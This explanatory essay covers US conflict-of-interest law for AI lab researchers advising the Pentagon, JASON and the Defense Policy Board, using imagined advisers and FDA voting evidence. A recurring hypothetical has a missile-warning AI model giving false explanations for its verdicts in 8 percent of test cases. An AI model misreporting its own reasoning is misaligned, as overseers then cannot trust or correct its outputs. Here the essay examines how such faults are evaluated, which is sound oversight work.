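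Better vetting might have caught him. British security officials had received a report in 1934 that he was a communist, but they discounted it because it came from Nazi Germany. Even the ten-year check for limited access could have missed his political past, because by December 1943 he had been out of Germany for just over ten years.

The citizenship rule would not have excluded two other Soviet sources at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, because both were born in New York. Hall explained decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

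## Lab salaries and equity under conflict-of-interest law

Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a US citizen with a security clearance can still commit a crime by advising the government on a matter that affects her own finances or her employer's. The law covers federal employees, including special government employees (SGEs), so it applies to the outside members of the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. It generally doesn't cover JASON's members, who work through a contractor. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful.

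Ruth is an imaginary alignment researcher with a TS/SCI clearance who works at a privately owned lab. She owns $1.2 million of the lab's shares outright, and the lab has promised her another $800,000 in shares if she stays for two more years. The Pentagon wants her on the Board.

### What section 208 prohibits

The statute, reprinted in the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, bars Ruth from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if she knows she has a financial interest in it. The interests of certain people and organizations connected to her count as her own. The bar applies only if the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on the interest, according to the government's rules for applying the statute, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208*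 (1996).

Giving advice counts as participation. Ruth's participation is personal if she does the work herself or actively supervises someone who does. It is substantial if her part is significant, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff, because that is peripheral to the case. A Board member who drafts technical findings is much more involved in the matter than the specialist is.

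A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them, such as one industry. A regulation for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a safety regulation for every employer in the country is not. A broad question can become a particular matter as officials narrow it. How the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally is too broad to count, but whether to close one pipeline in the war zone is a particular matter. Similarly, "How should the armed forces use AI?" is probably too broad, but "Which tests must a frontier model pass before the military can use it?" is probably a particular matter because it concerns only a handful of companies.

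An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the matter and the interest, and predictable if the possibility of gain or loss is real. In another of the regulation's examples, a university researcher sits on a committee that reviews a heart device, whose maker also pays his university to help develop a kidney device. He may review the heart device because the committee's verdict won't affect the kidney contract. If the committee reviewed the kidney device, he could not take part, because the university would have to do further testing to address the committee's concerns.

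Ruth's financial interest is what she could gain or lose from the matter, which may be far less than the value of her shares. Suppose a testing rule would cost her lab $10 million and the lab is worth $500 billion. Her $2 million stake, counting the promised shares, would lose about $40. If the rule could delay an important model and reduce the lab's value by 5 percent, she could lose $100,000. The statute has no minimum, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208* from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch. Either amount therefore disqualifies her unless an exemption or waiver applies.

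### Conflicts without shares

A lab employee has a conflict even if she owns no stock, because Section 208 treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own. An engineer who receives only a salary may not advise on a contract that her lab could win, even if the contract would not affect her pay.

The same goes for nonprofits and unpaid positions, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a guide for agencies' ethics officials. This affects many of the people who seem free of conflicts because they don't work for a lab:

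- A METR researcher couldn't advise on whether the Pentagon should pay METR to test its models. She could probably advise on a contract with OpenAI, even though METR accepted free access to OpenAI's models for its August investigation, because a Pentagon contract would be unlikely to have a direct effect on such gifts.
- A doctoral student who is negotiating for a job at Anthropic takes on Anthropic's interests for the purposes of section 208, even before he has an offer.
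- A professor is married to an OpenAI engineer. If the engineer receives only a salary, OpenAI's interests don't automatically become the professor's, though he still can't work on a matter that would affect his wife's job or pay. If she has OpenAI equity, the law treats it as his.
- A researcher left Google DeepMind in February and sold all her shares. Section 208 no longer stands in her way, but a separate impartiality rule applies for about a year. If DeepMind is a party to the matter and a reasonable person would question her impartiality, she needs permission to participate.

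The professor's case could be common in the Bay Area, where many AI researchers presumably live with other AI researchers. An official who asks candidates only about their own jobs would miss such cases.

### Keeping a lab job as an SGE

SGE status lets Ruth join the Board without leaving her lab. The 130-day limit applies to any period of 365 consecutive days, whether or not the government pays her. Section 209 normally prohibits outside employers from paying federal employees for their government work, but it exempts SGEs and unpaid staff. The lab could therefore keep paying Ruth's full salary while she attended Board meetings.

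This makes unpaid service much easier to accept. But it also means she remains the lab's employee, so its financial interests still count as hers.

Sections 203 and 205 also bar her, as an SGE, from representing the lab before a federal agency in a contract, investigation or other matter with specific parties if she has worked on that matter as an adviser. Once she has served the Pentagon for more than 60 days in the past 365, the ban extends to every such matter pending there, including those she hasn't worked on. If the lab's sales team regularly brought her to Pentagon meetings to answer technical questions, she would have to count her days of service. A six-week commitment, the length of JASON's summer session, would keep her under 60.

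After she leaves the Board, section 207 permanently bars her from contacting federal officials on the lab's behalf to influence a matter involving specific parties in which she participated substantially. She could still work on such a matter inside the lab. She may also give officials purely scientific or technological information under procedures the agency accepts. A one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies to some senior officials, but not to SGEs who served fewer than 60 days in their final year.

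These limits wouldn't greatly inconvenience most researchers. For instance, advising on a rule for all labs doesn't trigger a lifetime ban because the rule has no specific parties. Section 208 is the larger obstacle, particularly for people who own stock.

### Types of lab equity

Companies often give employees equity that vests, meaning the employee gains a full right to it only after working there for a set time. For conflict-of-interest purposes, the Office of Government Ethics counts unvested stock from the day the employee receives it.

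| Type of equity | What the employee has | When the potential conflict begins | Can the small-holdings exemption apply if the lab is listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock | Shares she owns | When she receives it | Yes |
| Restricted stock | Shares with conditions attached | When she receives it | Possibly |
| Stock options | A right to buy shares at a fixed price | When she receives them, even if unvested | Not until she buys the shares |
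| Restricted stock units (RSUs) | A promise of shares once she meets certain conditions | When she receives them, even if unvested | Not until she owns the shares |
| Phantom stock | A promise of cash linked to the share price | When she receives it | No |

Ruth's promised $800,000 is in RSUs. If a Pentagon decision doubled the lab's value, the shares she is waiting for would double in value too. If she expects to stay, she has as much reason to care about the price of those shares as of the ones she already owns.

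If she leaves the lab before the RSUs vest and forfeits them, they stop creating a conflict, but she gives up $800,000 to become a better candidate for an unpaid position.

### Small holdings and listed shares

The Office of Government Ethics has exempted some interests that it considers too small or remote to affect a person's work. One exemption covers publicly traded shares below certain limits, which include shares owned by the person's spouse and minor children:

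- In a matter with specific parties, such as a contract, the limit is $15,000 across all the affected companies.
- If the companies are affected but aren't parties, the limit is $25,000.
- In a matter that affects a whole class, such as a rule for one industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of the affected companies.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The office's list of current rulemaking, *Public Participation Opportunities*, whose latest entry was from July 2026, showed no pending change to the exemptions.

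Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any value, even if they contain shares in AI companies. A fund that concentrates on one sector is exempt up to $50,000. A retirement account in ordinary index funds is therefore unlikely to create a conflict of interest for an adviser.

The exemption for shares requires a listing on a US exchange, which Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has. Anthropic and OpenAI started as private companies, and while a lab remains private, even $100 of its stock is not exempt. A listing would make the exemption available to the lab's shareholders, but Ruth's shares still would not qualify because they are worth far more than any of the limits. Her RSUs could not qualify until they became shares.

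Listing a lab's shares on a stock exchange would probably help mainly by making them easier to sell, since private companies often restrict when employees may sell and to whom. A public share price would also make it easier for an ethics official to work out what an adviser stands to gain or lose.

### The exemption for committee members' jobs

The exemption for shares doesn't remove the conflict that comes from a job. A separate exemption lets SGEs on federal advisory committees, which include the Board, take part in a matter that affects a whole class even if their outside employer belongs to it. In the Code of Federal Regulations' example, a chemist at a drug company advises on standards for AIDS vaccine trials while her employer is developing such a vaccine. She may participate because the standards affect her employer only as one member of the industry.

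The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* lists three limits on this exemption. The matter can't have a special or distinct effect on the member or her employer. The member must be an employee of the company, not a consultant or other independent contractor. And the exemption doesn't cover stock or other financial interests in the employer, which appears to exclude RSUs.

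One of the regulation's examples is close to Ruth's situation. An engineer who works for a large defense contractor and owns $20,000 of its stock joins a Pentagon committee on the next generation of laser-guided missiles. The exemption covers his job but not the stock, so he may not work on committee matters affecting his employer without a waiver or another exemption. Unlike Ruth, he might qualify for the exemption for small holdings if the shares are publicly traded and the committee's work affects the whole industry, because he has less than $25,000 in one company.

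Because there are so few frontier labs, the limit on special effects could matter a good deal. The regulation includes a comparable example in its exemption for staff on leave from universities. In that example, a grant program for jet engine research is open to every university, but only two or three have the equipment to win a grant. The program has a distinct effect on those few, so a person on leave from one of them may not help develop it. A testing rule for "all AI developers" could raise the same problem if only Ruth's lab had a model powerful enough to fall under it.

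### The two waivers

If no exemption applies, the government can still waive the conflict under Section 208, which provides two waivers with different standards. The official who appoints the adviser, or that official's delegate, must issue either one in writing before the adviser starts work on the matter.

The first waiver, under section 208(b)(1), is available to any federal employee. The official granting it must find that the employee's interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her services. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* allows the official to consider how much money is at stake, how large the holding is compared with her other assets, and how much discretion she has. The official may also consider how much the government needs her and whether it could change her duties to reduce the conflict, but testimonials to her good character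 are irrelevant.

The second waiver, under section 208(b)(3), is open only to SGEs who serve on, or are being considered for, a federal advisory committee. The official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict, so even a large interest can be waived. The official may consider how unusual her qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the conflict.

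This waiver fits Ruth's situation better, since it would be hard to call $2 million insubstantial. The Pentagon would still have to explain why it needs her in particular, which would be easier for a question about the largest training runs than for one that researchers without lab stock could answer.

An official who has already decided to appoint someone may be too ready to certify that the Pentagon needs her. As a check, officials must consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable and send it a copy of the waiver. The public can also request a copy, though agencies may withhold classified and certain other information.

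Members of an advisory body outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act can use neither the second waiver nor the exemption for members' jobs. Suppose the Pentagon's AI office hires a lab engineer directly as an SGE consultant and asks her about a testing rule for all labs. Even if she owns no stock, she would need a waiver under section 208(b)(1) to answer. As a Board member, she could give the same advice without a waiver, as long as the rule had no special effect on her employer.

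### The missile commission of 1983

The government faced a similar problem in January 1983, when it was setting up the President's Commission on Strategic Forces to advise on the MX nuclear missile and where to base it. One potential member was a consultant to one of the missile's main contractors. The Pentagon asked the Justice Department how to decide whether to grant him a waiver.

The reply, the Department of Justice's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws* (1983), left the decision to the president or the White House counsel but explained how to approach it. The consulting contract was presumably worth $50,000, or around $170,000 in today's money. Officials could compare that with the man's income and wealth, but the amount itself was far more important, so an adviser's wealth alone couldn't justify a large interest.

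A waiver would also be harder to justify if he advised the contractor on the same defense questions the commission would consider, or if he had worked with the contractor for a long time. Both factors would count against a waiver for Ruth if the Board asked her about her own specialty.

A commission only gives advice, so its effect on the contractor was somewhat remote. But according to the opinion, the expert's background and stature could make his advice especially influential. The same would be true of the only AI specialist on a board.

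The Justice Department warned against two arguments for granting a waiver. It thought officials could cite the commission's importance to national security just as convincingly to refuse one. It also advised against relying on the man's reputation for integrity, because Congress had passed section 208 partly to avoid such subjective judgments. Refusing a waiver would also become awkward if people took it as an insult.

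The 1983 opinion treated the government's need for a particular person with caution, because the waiver standard at the time didn't mention it. Witnesses had suggested a "national interest" test while Congress was considering the law, but Congress didn't adopt one. In 1989, Congress added a waiver based on need for members of federal advisory committees. The opinion is still useful for interpreting section 208(b)(1), but it understates how much weight an official can now give to Ruth's expertise if she joins the Board.

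### Three questions for Ruth

Suppose the Pentagon asks Ruth for advice on three matters. The first is whether it should spend more of its research budget on making automated systems reliable. The second is a rule requiring all frontier labs to test their models for hidden behavior before the military uses them. The third is an AI contract her lab is bidding on. Individual purchases are outside the Board's remit, so the Pentagon's AI office would have to hire her separately as a consultant to advise on the contract.

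| Question | Type of matter | Her job | Her $2 million in equity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research priorities | Probably too broad to be a particular matter | No conflict under section 208 | No conflict under section 208 | She may advise |
| Testing rule for all labs | Particular matter affecting a class | Exempt, unless the rule has a special effect on her lab | Not exempt | She needs a waiver, most likely under section 208(b)(3) |
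| Contract her lab is bidding for | Particular matter with specific parties | Not exempt | Not exempt | She should stay out of it |

Ruth could own $200 million of lab stock and still discuss general research priorities, because section 208 covers only particular matters. But she would have to be careful once someone proposed a fund to buy access to frontier models, because the discussion would then concern a small group of companies that includes her own. The Board's staff should spot this before the meeting, because she may not realize that the legal position has changed.

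If the testing rule required only cheap, quick tests, Ruth might lose a few dollars, and an official could consider the more demanding waiver under section 208(b)(1). The official may also consider the full value of her holding and its importance to her finances. If the rule could delay a model's release, that waiver would be very hard to defend, and the official would have to rely on the Pentagon's need for her.

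A colleague with no equity could advise on the rule without a waiver. A colleague with $20,000 in ordinary shares and no RSUs could do the same if the lab were publicly traded. Recently hired researchers are more likely to have such small holdings, though many also have unvested equity.

The waiver based on need isn't available for the contract, because Ruth would be a consultant and not a member of a federal advisory committee. The official would instead have to find that her $2 million and her employer's bid were unlikely to affect her advice, which isn't credible. Even if her lab withdrew its bid, she might still be unable to help. In another of the regulation's examples, a member of a Food and Drug Administration committee owns $20,000 of stock in a company whose drug competes with the one under review. This counts as a financial interest, and the member may participate only because the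 holding is under the $25,000 limit. A contract that strengthened a rival lab could likewise affect Ruth's shares.

### Selling the shares

If Ruth sold her $1.2 million in shares but stayed at the lab, she would still have a conflict because of her RSUs and her job. She could advise on general research priorities, as before, but would still need a waiver for the testing rule. To remove the conflict completely, she would also have to leave the lab and give up whatever hadn't vested.

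The lab could soften the loss by letting Ruth's RSUs vest early. The Office of Government Ethics warns that, for a permanent federal employee, this could be an illegal addition to a government salary. That ban doesn't apply to SGEs, but early vesting worth more than $10,000 can still count as a special payment from a former employer. For two years, Ruth might then have to stay out of matters in which the lab was a party. A payment under an existing plan that treated all departing employees alike would be easier to defend.

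Selling could also produce a large tax bill. Under Section 1043 of the tax code, officials whom the government tells to sell can sometimes defer the tax if they obtain a certificate before the sale and put the proceeds into approved investments, but the section excludes SGEs. If Ruth had gained $1 million on her shares and paid a combined federal and state rate of 30 percent, she would owe $300,000 for that year. She might have had to pay the tax eventually anyway, but a full-time official in her position could postpone it.

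The rules therefore give the least tax relief to people who serve only part-time. A researcher who planned to leave her lab and diversify her savings might not mind. Few others seem likely to sell over a million dollars of stock in a fast-growing company to attend a few meetings a year.

### JASON and organizational conflicts

If Ruth joined JASON instead, section 208 would generally not apply, because JASON's members are not federal employees, so she would not need a waiver or exemption. She could in principle study the missile-warning model even if her own lab had built it, provided that JASON, its contractor and the sponsor let her.

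The contractor is subject to rules on organizational conflicts of interest, which cover its own interests that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in government contracts. Federal purchasing officials generally check whether a contractor might evaluate its own products, write the requirements for a contract it hopes to win, or learn a competitor's secrets through government work. If so, they can exclude the contractor from certain work, restrict the flow of information inside the company, or ask someone else to do the evaluation.

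These rules would matter a great deal if the Pentagon paid Ruth's lab to supply her as an adviser, because the lab could end up evaluating its own model. MITRE doesn't sell frontier models, so it could run a JASON study of the missile-warning system without an obvious organizational conflict. But Ruth, not MITRE, owns her shares, so a check of MITRE's business interests could miss them.

Federal rules also cover the personal conflicts of contractors' employees, but they focus on people who help the government with purchasing, for example by evaluating bids. They probably don't cover a scientific study of why a model gives false explanations. The clearance process wouldn't necessarily address these conflicts either, since an adjudicator may have no concerns about a fortune in lab stock if it is well documented.

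JASON and its sponsors therefore have more freedom than the Board to use lab employees, and more responsibility for checking on them. A sponsor could let Ruth explain to the other members how labs train models but keep her out of the findings on her own lab's system. The Pentagon could also use its next contract to require every JASON member to disclose any equity in AI companies, including unvested stock and a spouse's holdings, and to stay out of studies that could affect its value.

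## Loyalties and secrets that the law does not cover

An adviser can comply with section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, and still find it hard to judge freely. Suppose the Pentagon is considering a lab's model for missile warning and has a classified evaluation of it. The evaluators found that the model's explanation for its verdict was false in 8 percent of test cases, and JASON wants someone who can say whether retraining would fix this. It invites Omar, an imaginary alignment researcher at a rival lab who has a TS/SCI clearance and has sold all his shares.

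### Four threats besides money

An official can often put a figure on a financial conflict. Omar's remaining problems are harder to price.

Suppose an adviser on a JASON study of an AI model would like to work for the lab that built it, but has told nobody. Section 208 covers job negotiations but not a private hope, which could still lead him to soften a harsh finding. JASON could ask him to promise not to join that lab for a year after the study, which would at least reduce the temptation.

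Omar also owes his present employer confidentiality. He remembers that his lab once retrained a model to remove a similar fault and that the fault came back within weeks, but he has signed an agreement not to reveal this. If he says nothing, the other members may recommend retraining. If he tells them retraining won't work but can't say why, they have to take his word. He isn't biased here, and his security clearance doesn't release him from the agreement. Only his lab can do that, so JASON's contractor would be wise to ask for a written release before the study starts.

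The evaluation creates a different problem because it describes how the rival trained its model. A month later, Omar's colleagues propose a method that he knows failed at the other lab. He can't warn them without using a competitor's secret, but if he keeps quiet, they will waste the money. Federal ethics rules forbid advisers who are government employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, and a contractor can write similar terms into an agreement. Omar will still remember what he read, so the rival lab might refuse to cooperate with the next study.

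Omar once published an essay arguing that nobody should trust a language model's explanation of its own behavior. The evaluation supports his position, and a finding that retraining works would embarrass him. Every expert has opinions, so having one can't disqualify him. A reasonable check is to ask him, before he opens the file, what result would change his mind. If he can name one, the study could test his view, but otherwise he is there as an advocate.

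These threats call for different remedies, as becomes clear if Omar quits his job:

| Threat | What happens if Omar leaves his lab |
|---|---|
| Financial conflict | Mostly ends, since he has already sold his shares |
| Hope of future employment | Probably gets stronger, because he needs a job |
| Confidentiality owed to an employer | Continues under the agreement he signed |
| Access to a rival's secrets | Eases, unless he joins another lab |
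| Public commitment to a view | Stays the same |

### People outside the labs

JASON could instead invite Dana, the researcher who tests models for a nonprofit in Berkeley. She has no competing product, so the rival's secrets are safer with her. But her nonprofit needs early access to the next model from the lab she would be judging, and she might worry about losing that access. A similar worry affected some of METR's editing of its OpenAI report, and an evaluator embedded inside a lab would face it every day.

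Dana's nonprofit may also depend on grants from a few donors. One of the largest funders of alignment research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. That doesn't show that any grantee has been lenient toward Anthropic, and a donor who worries about AI could just as well welcome an alarming report. Either way, Dana knows who funds her work, and section 208 might not cover that tie, because a finding about one model rarely has a direct and predictable effect on a grant.

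The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts patient and consumer representatives on its advisory committees, and some are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' conflicts. A security board that checked only whether its members worked for a lab would similarly miss their ties to nonprofits that labs fund.

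A professor may have a grant from a lab that pays for two doctoral students, or a consulting contract with the lab. Section 208 covers an employer's financial interests but not a client's, so a consultant to the lab has a conflict under that section only if the study could affect her contract. The separate impartiality rule may still apply. She may also be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and several of her former students may work at the lab.

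An engineer at the defense company that builds the rest of the warning system would want the model to pass, because a failure would delay the whole contract. He also depends on the Pentagon in a way that Omar doesn't. A company that sells mostly to one customer has reason not to tell that customer that its favorite program doesn't work.

The retired national-laboratory physicist may have none of these ties, but she can't judge the model. Anyone who can judge it probably has some, so JASON has to decide which ties matter for the question it is studying.

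### Whether ties sway votes

The best evidence that ties matter comes from the FDA's committees of outside experts, which vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who also worked on the 2026 paper, studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties with members who had ties to the company seeking approval, its competitors or both.

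Members tied only to the applicant were more likely to vote in its favor (odds ratio 1.49). If a member without ties has a 50 percent chance of voting for a drug, a member with an exclusive tie has a chance of about 60 percent. For members who sat on an advisory board for the applicant and for no competitor, the chance is about 83 percent (odds ratio 4.97). Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors showed no statistically significant bias (odds ratio 1.16).

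The study doesn't quite establish that ties to several companies cancel out. A rough calculation from the published ratios and p-values suggests that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. The advisory board ratio is also imprecise, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 to about 15.

The votes also don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire a doctor as an adviser because she already likes its drugs. This matters less to a sponsor choosing a panel than to a judge deciding whether someone was corrupt, because the panel leans toward the company either way.

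A member's bias doesn't necessarily change the result. In a 2006 *JAMA* article on FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting they studied. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined whether members' characteristics, including conflicts, predicted the recommendations of a single committee on drugs for digestive diseases. The study covers far fewer votes than the hundreds of meetings in Pham-Kanter's data, so it is a weaker test of a modest bias.

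These results apply only partly to AI advice. The FDA had already screened the members, and *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) describes how the agency regularly waived conflicts, using tests much like those for the two section 208 waivers. Pham-Kanter therefore measured bias among people whom officials considered acceptable. A lab employee with a salary and unvested shares has a much stronger exclusive tie than a doctor who gives paid advice a few times a year, so the drug figures may understate the problem.

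An FDA committee might have a dozen specialists who can argue with each other. If JASON has only one person who understands language models, that person's leaning could decide the finding, and Lurie's reassuring result would not apply. Secrecy makes this worse, because outside scientists can't read the report and object to it.

### The Defense Policy Board

The Pentagon is currently fairly tolerant of outside interests. Its Defense Policy Board advises on strategic planning, the policy side of force structure and modernization, and regional defense, according to the official announcement reproduced in sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026). None of the 15 members Hegseth appointed in June 2026 seems to be an AI researcher, but several have investments or clients in military technology.

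Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military intervention, first counted these ties in *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. The headline goes further than the article, which says that at least eight members have close ties to "the defense industry and foreign governments." The table compares the article's account of those eight members with other biographies, where these exist.

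| Member | Link | Current tie to Pentagon suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | His venture firm backs Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI | Yes, through the firm's investments |
| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir | Yes |
| Christopher Williams | Runs a consultancy whose clients include large defense contractors | Yes |
| Mike Garcia | Former Raytheon vice president, now at the consultancy WestExec | Probably |
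| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at a consultancy focused on defense and AI | Probably |
| Tom Feddo | Founded a national-security consultancy | Unclear |
| Blake Masters | Invests in technology start-ups and advises them | Unclear |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for Saudi Arabia | No, the tie is to a foreign government |

Wold works at Palantir, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Former DOJ Official Theodore Wold Joins Heritage as Visiting Fellow for Law and Technology* and the Buckley Institute's *Theo Wold speaks to Buckley Fellows* (2026). Williams also sits on a cybersecurity company's advisory board, according to Everfox's *Chris Williams*.

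Garcia's strongest current link, which Responsible Statecraft left out, is his role as a principal at WestExec, confirmed by the firm's profile, *The Honorable Mike Garcia*. In July, WestExec Advisors (2026) advertised its "extensive work" with defense-technology companies. The National Security Institute's *Thomas P. Feddo, NSI Fellow, Selected as Member of New Defense Policy Board* (2026) describes Feddo's career in sanctions and foreign investment and names no defense client.

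By a strict count, therefore, three members (20 percent of the board) have clear ties to Pentagon suppliers, and two more probably have ties, which would raise the share to 33 percent. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, found that 9 of the 30 members in 2003, or 30 percent, had ties to companies with defense contracts. On similar definitions, the new board may be no more closely tied to defense contractors than the 2003 board was.

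The list of eight could also be too short. It omits Kenneth Jones, who founded a family investment office, according to NoonPost's *Who influences the Pentagon?* (2026). It also omits retired Admiral Chas Richard, the president of IDA, a nonprofit that runs research centers for government sponsors (IDA, 2026). IDA isn't a weapons company, but it depends on keeping those sponsors satisfied.

NoonPost also reports that the new board has two academics, down from four in 2024, and four people from consulting and government relations, up from two. The article calls Feddo both "Vilsack" and "Vought", so its counts may be unreliable.

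All of this may be legal. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Andreessen's seat as legal even though his firm has invested billions in areas the board advises on. Wold would normally have to stay out of advice on a Palantir contract. He could probably still recommend that the armed forces adopt AI faster, even though Palantir would very likely benefit, because that advice is too broad to be a particular matter.

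Andreessen is also well known for arguing, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, that the West should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can." If the board discussed slowing the use of AI in weapons until it was better tested, he would have to contradict that public commitment to agree. His firm has also invested in OpenAI, according to The Hill, as quoted in *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth Is Quietly Continuing to Refashion the 'Department of War'*, from the opinion newsletter The UnPopulist.

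The Pentagon's argument for such appointments is that members would share experience "from across the government and private sector," as an official told the Daily Caller News Foundation (reported in The Lion's *China hawks, tech investors and former lawmakers*). An investor who has watched 50 military start-ups fail knows things that a career official doesn't. But the public can't check how the Pentagon manages the conflicts of interest that come with this experience. Members' financial disclosures are usually confidential, and NoonPost found no public recusals or waivers for the new members as of July 15, 2026. Nobody outside the Pentagon could repeat Pham-Kanter's study for this board, because that study relied on the FDA publishing both members' votes and their financial interests.

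### Should lab staff be members?

One position is to exclude anyone who currently works for a lab. The best argument for it is that, in the drug evidence, an exclusive tie to a company predicts votes in its favor, and a board may have only one AI specialist, with nobody to correct her. Exclusion also reassures labs that their competitors won't read their secrets. A board can still question lab employees as witnesses, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

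Witnesses answer only the questions people ask them, and an uncleared lab engineer who has never heard of the exercise calendar can't suggest that the warning model might rely on it. Excluding lab employees also protects independence less than it seems to, because former employees may still own shares and nonprofits still need access. It would be odd for the Pentagon to turn away a salaried engineer over her employer while seating an OpenAI investor on another board.

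Others would admit lab staff but require them to disclose their interests and stay out of matters that affect their employer. Federal law already works roughly this way. Most questions a board gets don't concern one lab's product, and a current employee can help with those at little risk. A researcher who knows about the largest training runs could spend most of the summer on useful work and sit out the one study that affects their employer.

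But recusal works badly when there are only a few labs. A study of one lab's model also affects its competitors, so Omar might have to recuse himself just when JASON needs him. Disclosure can also backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Students guessing at coins are in a very different position from scientists with reputations to protect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

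The remaining option is to seat people from several rival labs and let them check one another. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models. If an OpenAI researcher claims that retraining will fix the warning model, a Google DeepMind researcher can tell the board what usually goes wrong.

Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties does not support this, because it concerns individuals who each had ties to several companies. On a panel with one member from each of four labs, every member would have an exclusive tie, and whenever one of those labs was under review, the other three members would work for its competitors. When the labs' interests coincide, the members would no longer balance one another. All four might oppose an expensive testing rule or favor a larger budget for military AI, and their agreement would look like a scientific consensus. A balanced panel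 also spreads each lab's secrets to the other three.

For general advice on how models fail, disclosure and recusal seem sufficient, and a second lab employee on the panel would help. For a classified evaluation of one lab's model, there is a much stronger case for excluding both that lab's employees and its rivals' from work on the findings. If his lab lets him describe what it has tried, Omar could brief JASON on retraining before anyone shows him the evaluation. Dana could then read the evaluation and help write the findings, if JASON knows who funds her nonprofit and which labs give it access.

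## How many suitable people remain

JASON's plan for the missile-warning study works only if Dana and Omar agree to take part and the Pentagon accepts them. Some researchers who could meet every legal requirement will decline, and officials may reject others because of where they have worked. Any estimate of how many people remain has to account for both groups, but there is little evidence on how often researchers decline or officials reject them.

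### What service costs an expert

JASON reportedly paid its members $1,200 a day in 2019. Someone who worked all 30 weekdays of a six-week summer session would have earned $36,000. The Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board pays its members nothing.

The appeal of $36,000 depends on the job a person leaves for the summer. The table assumes unpaid leave, and all the yearly pay figures are invented.

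| Person | Yearly pay | Pay given up for six weeks | Result after JASON's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who works at a lab | $700,000, including shares | $81,000 | Loses $45,000 |
| Dana, who works at a nonprofit | $200,000 | $23,000 | Gains $13,000 |
| A professor with no summer salary | $180,000 | Nothing | Gains $36,000 |

The fee suits the professor best. Ruth's lab could cover her loss by continuing to pay her, but it might prefer to keep her at work. LawAI warns that employers may resist lending specialists in a crisis because they need those specialists most then.

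A loss of $45,000 probably wouldn't deter someone with $1.2 million in shares, but the time away might. Current OpenAI staff knew about their agents' message boards three or four months before outsiders could, and six weeks is more than a third of that head start. Ruth could come back to find that her team had trained the next model without her. She would also have to accept prepublication review.

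Some specialists will accept considerable drawbacks to work on a problem they think is important. METR, for example, took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents. Many alignment researchers would want to investigate a classified warning system that produces false explanations for its verdicts, but no one is allowed to describe such a problem to them before they apply.

Others object to military work. An alignment researcher might refuse to help build a weapon but gladly look for faults in one. Another might refuse to do either, reasoning that the military will use a weapon once it has been tested. An employer's policies are a poor guide to what its staff think. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's models since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. Its staff presumably differ in whether they are comfortable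 with that.

### Whom officials will appoint

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best available evidence on whether officials will appoint people from a lab they distrust. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with it.

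As the court describes them, these measures concerned products and contracts. They didn't bar Anthropic's employees from holding clearances or joining advisory bodies. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency had earlier given the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. Hegseth's order could still have discouraged JASON's contractor from paying an Anthropic researcher for a summer's advice. Such a payment is not obviously commercial activity with Anthropic, but a cautious lawyer might have advised against it.

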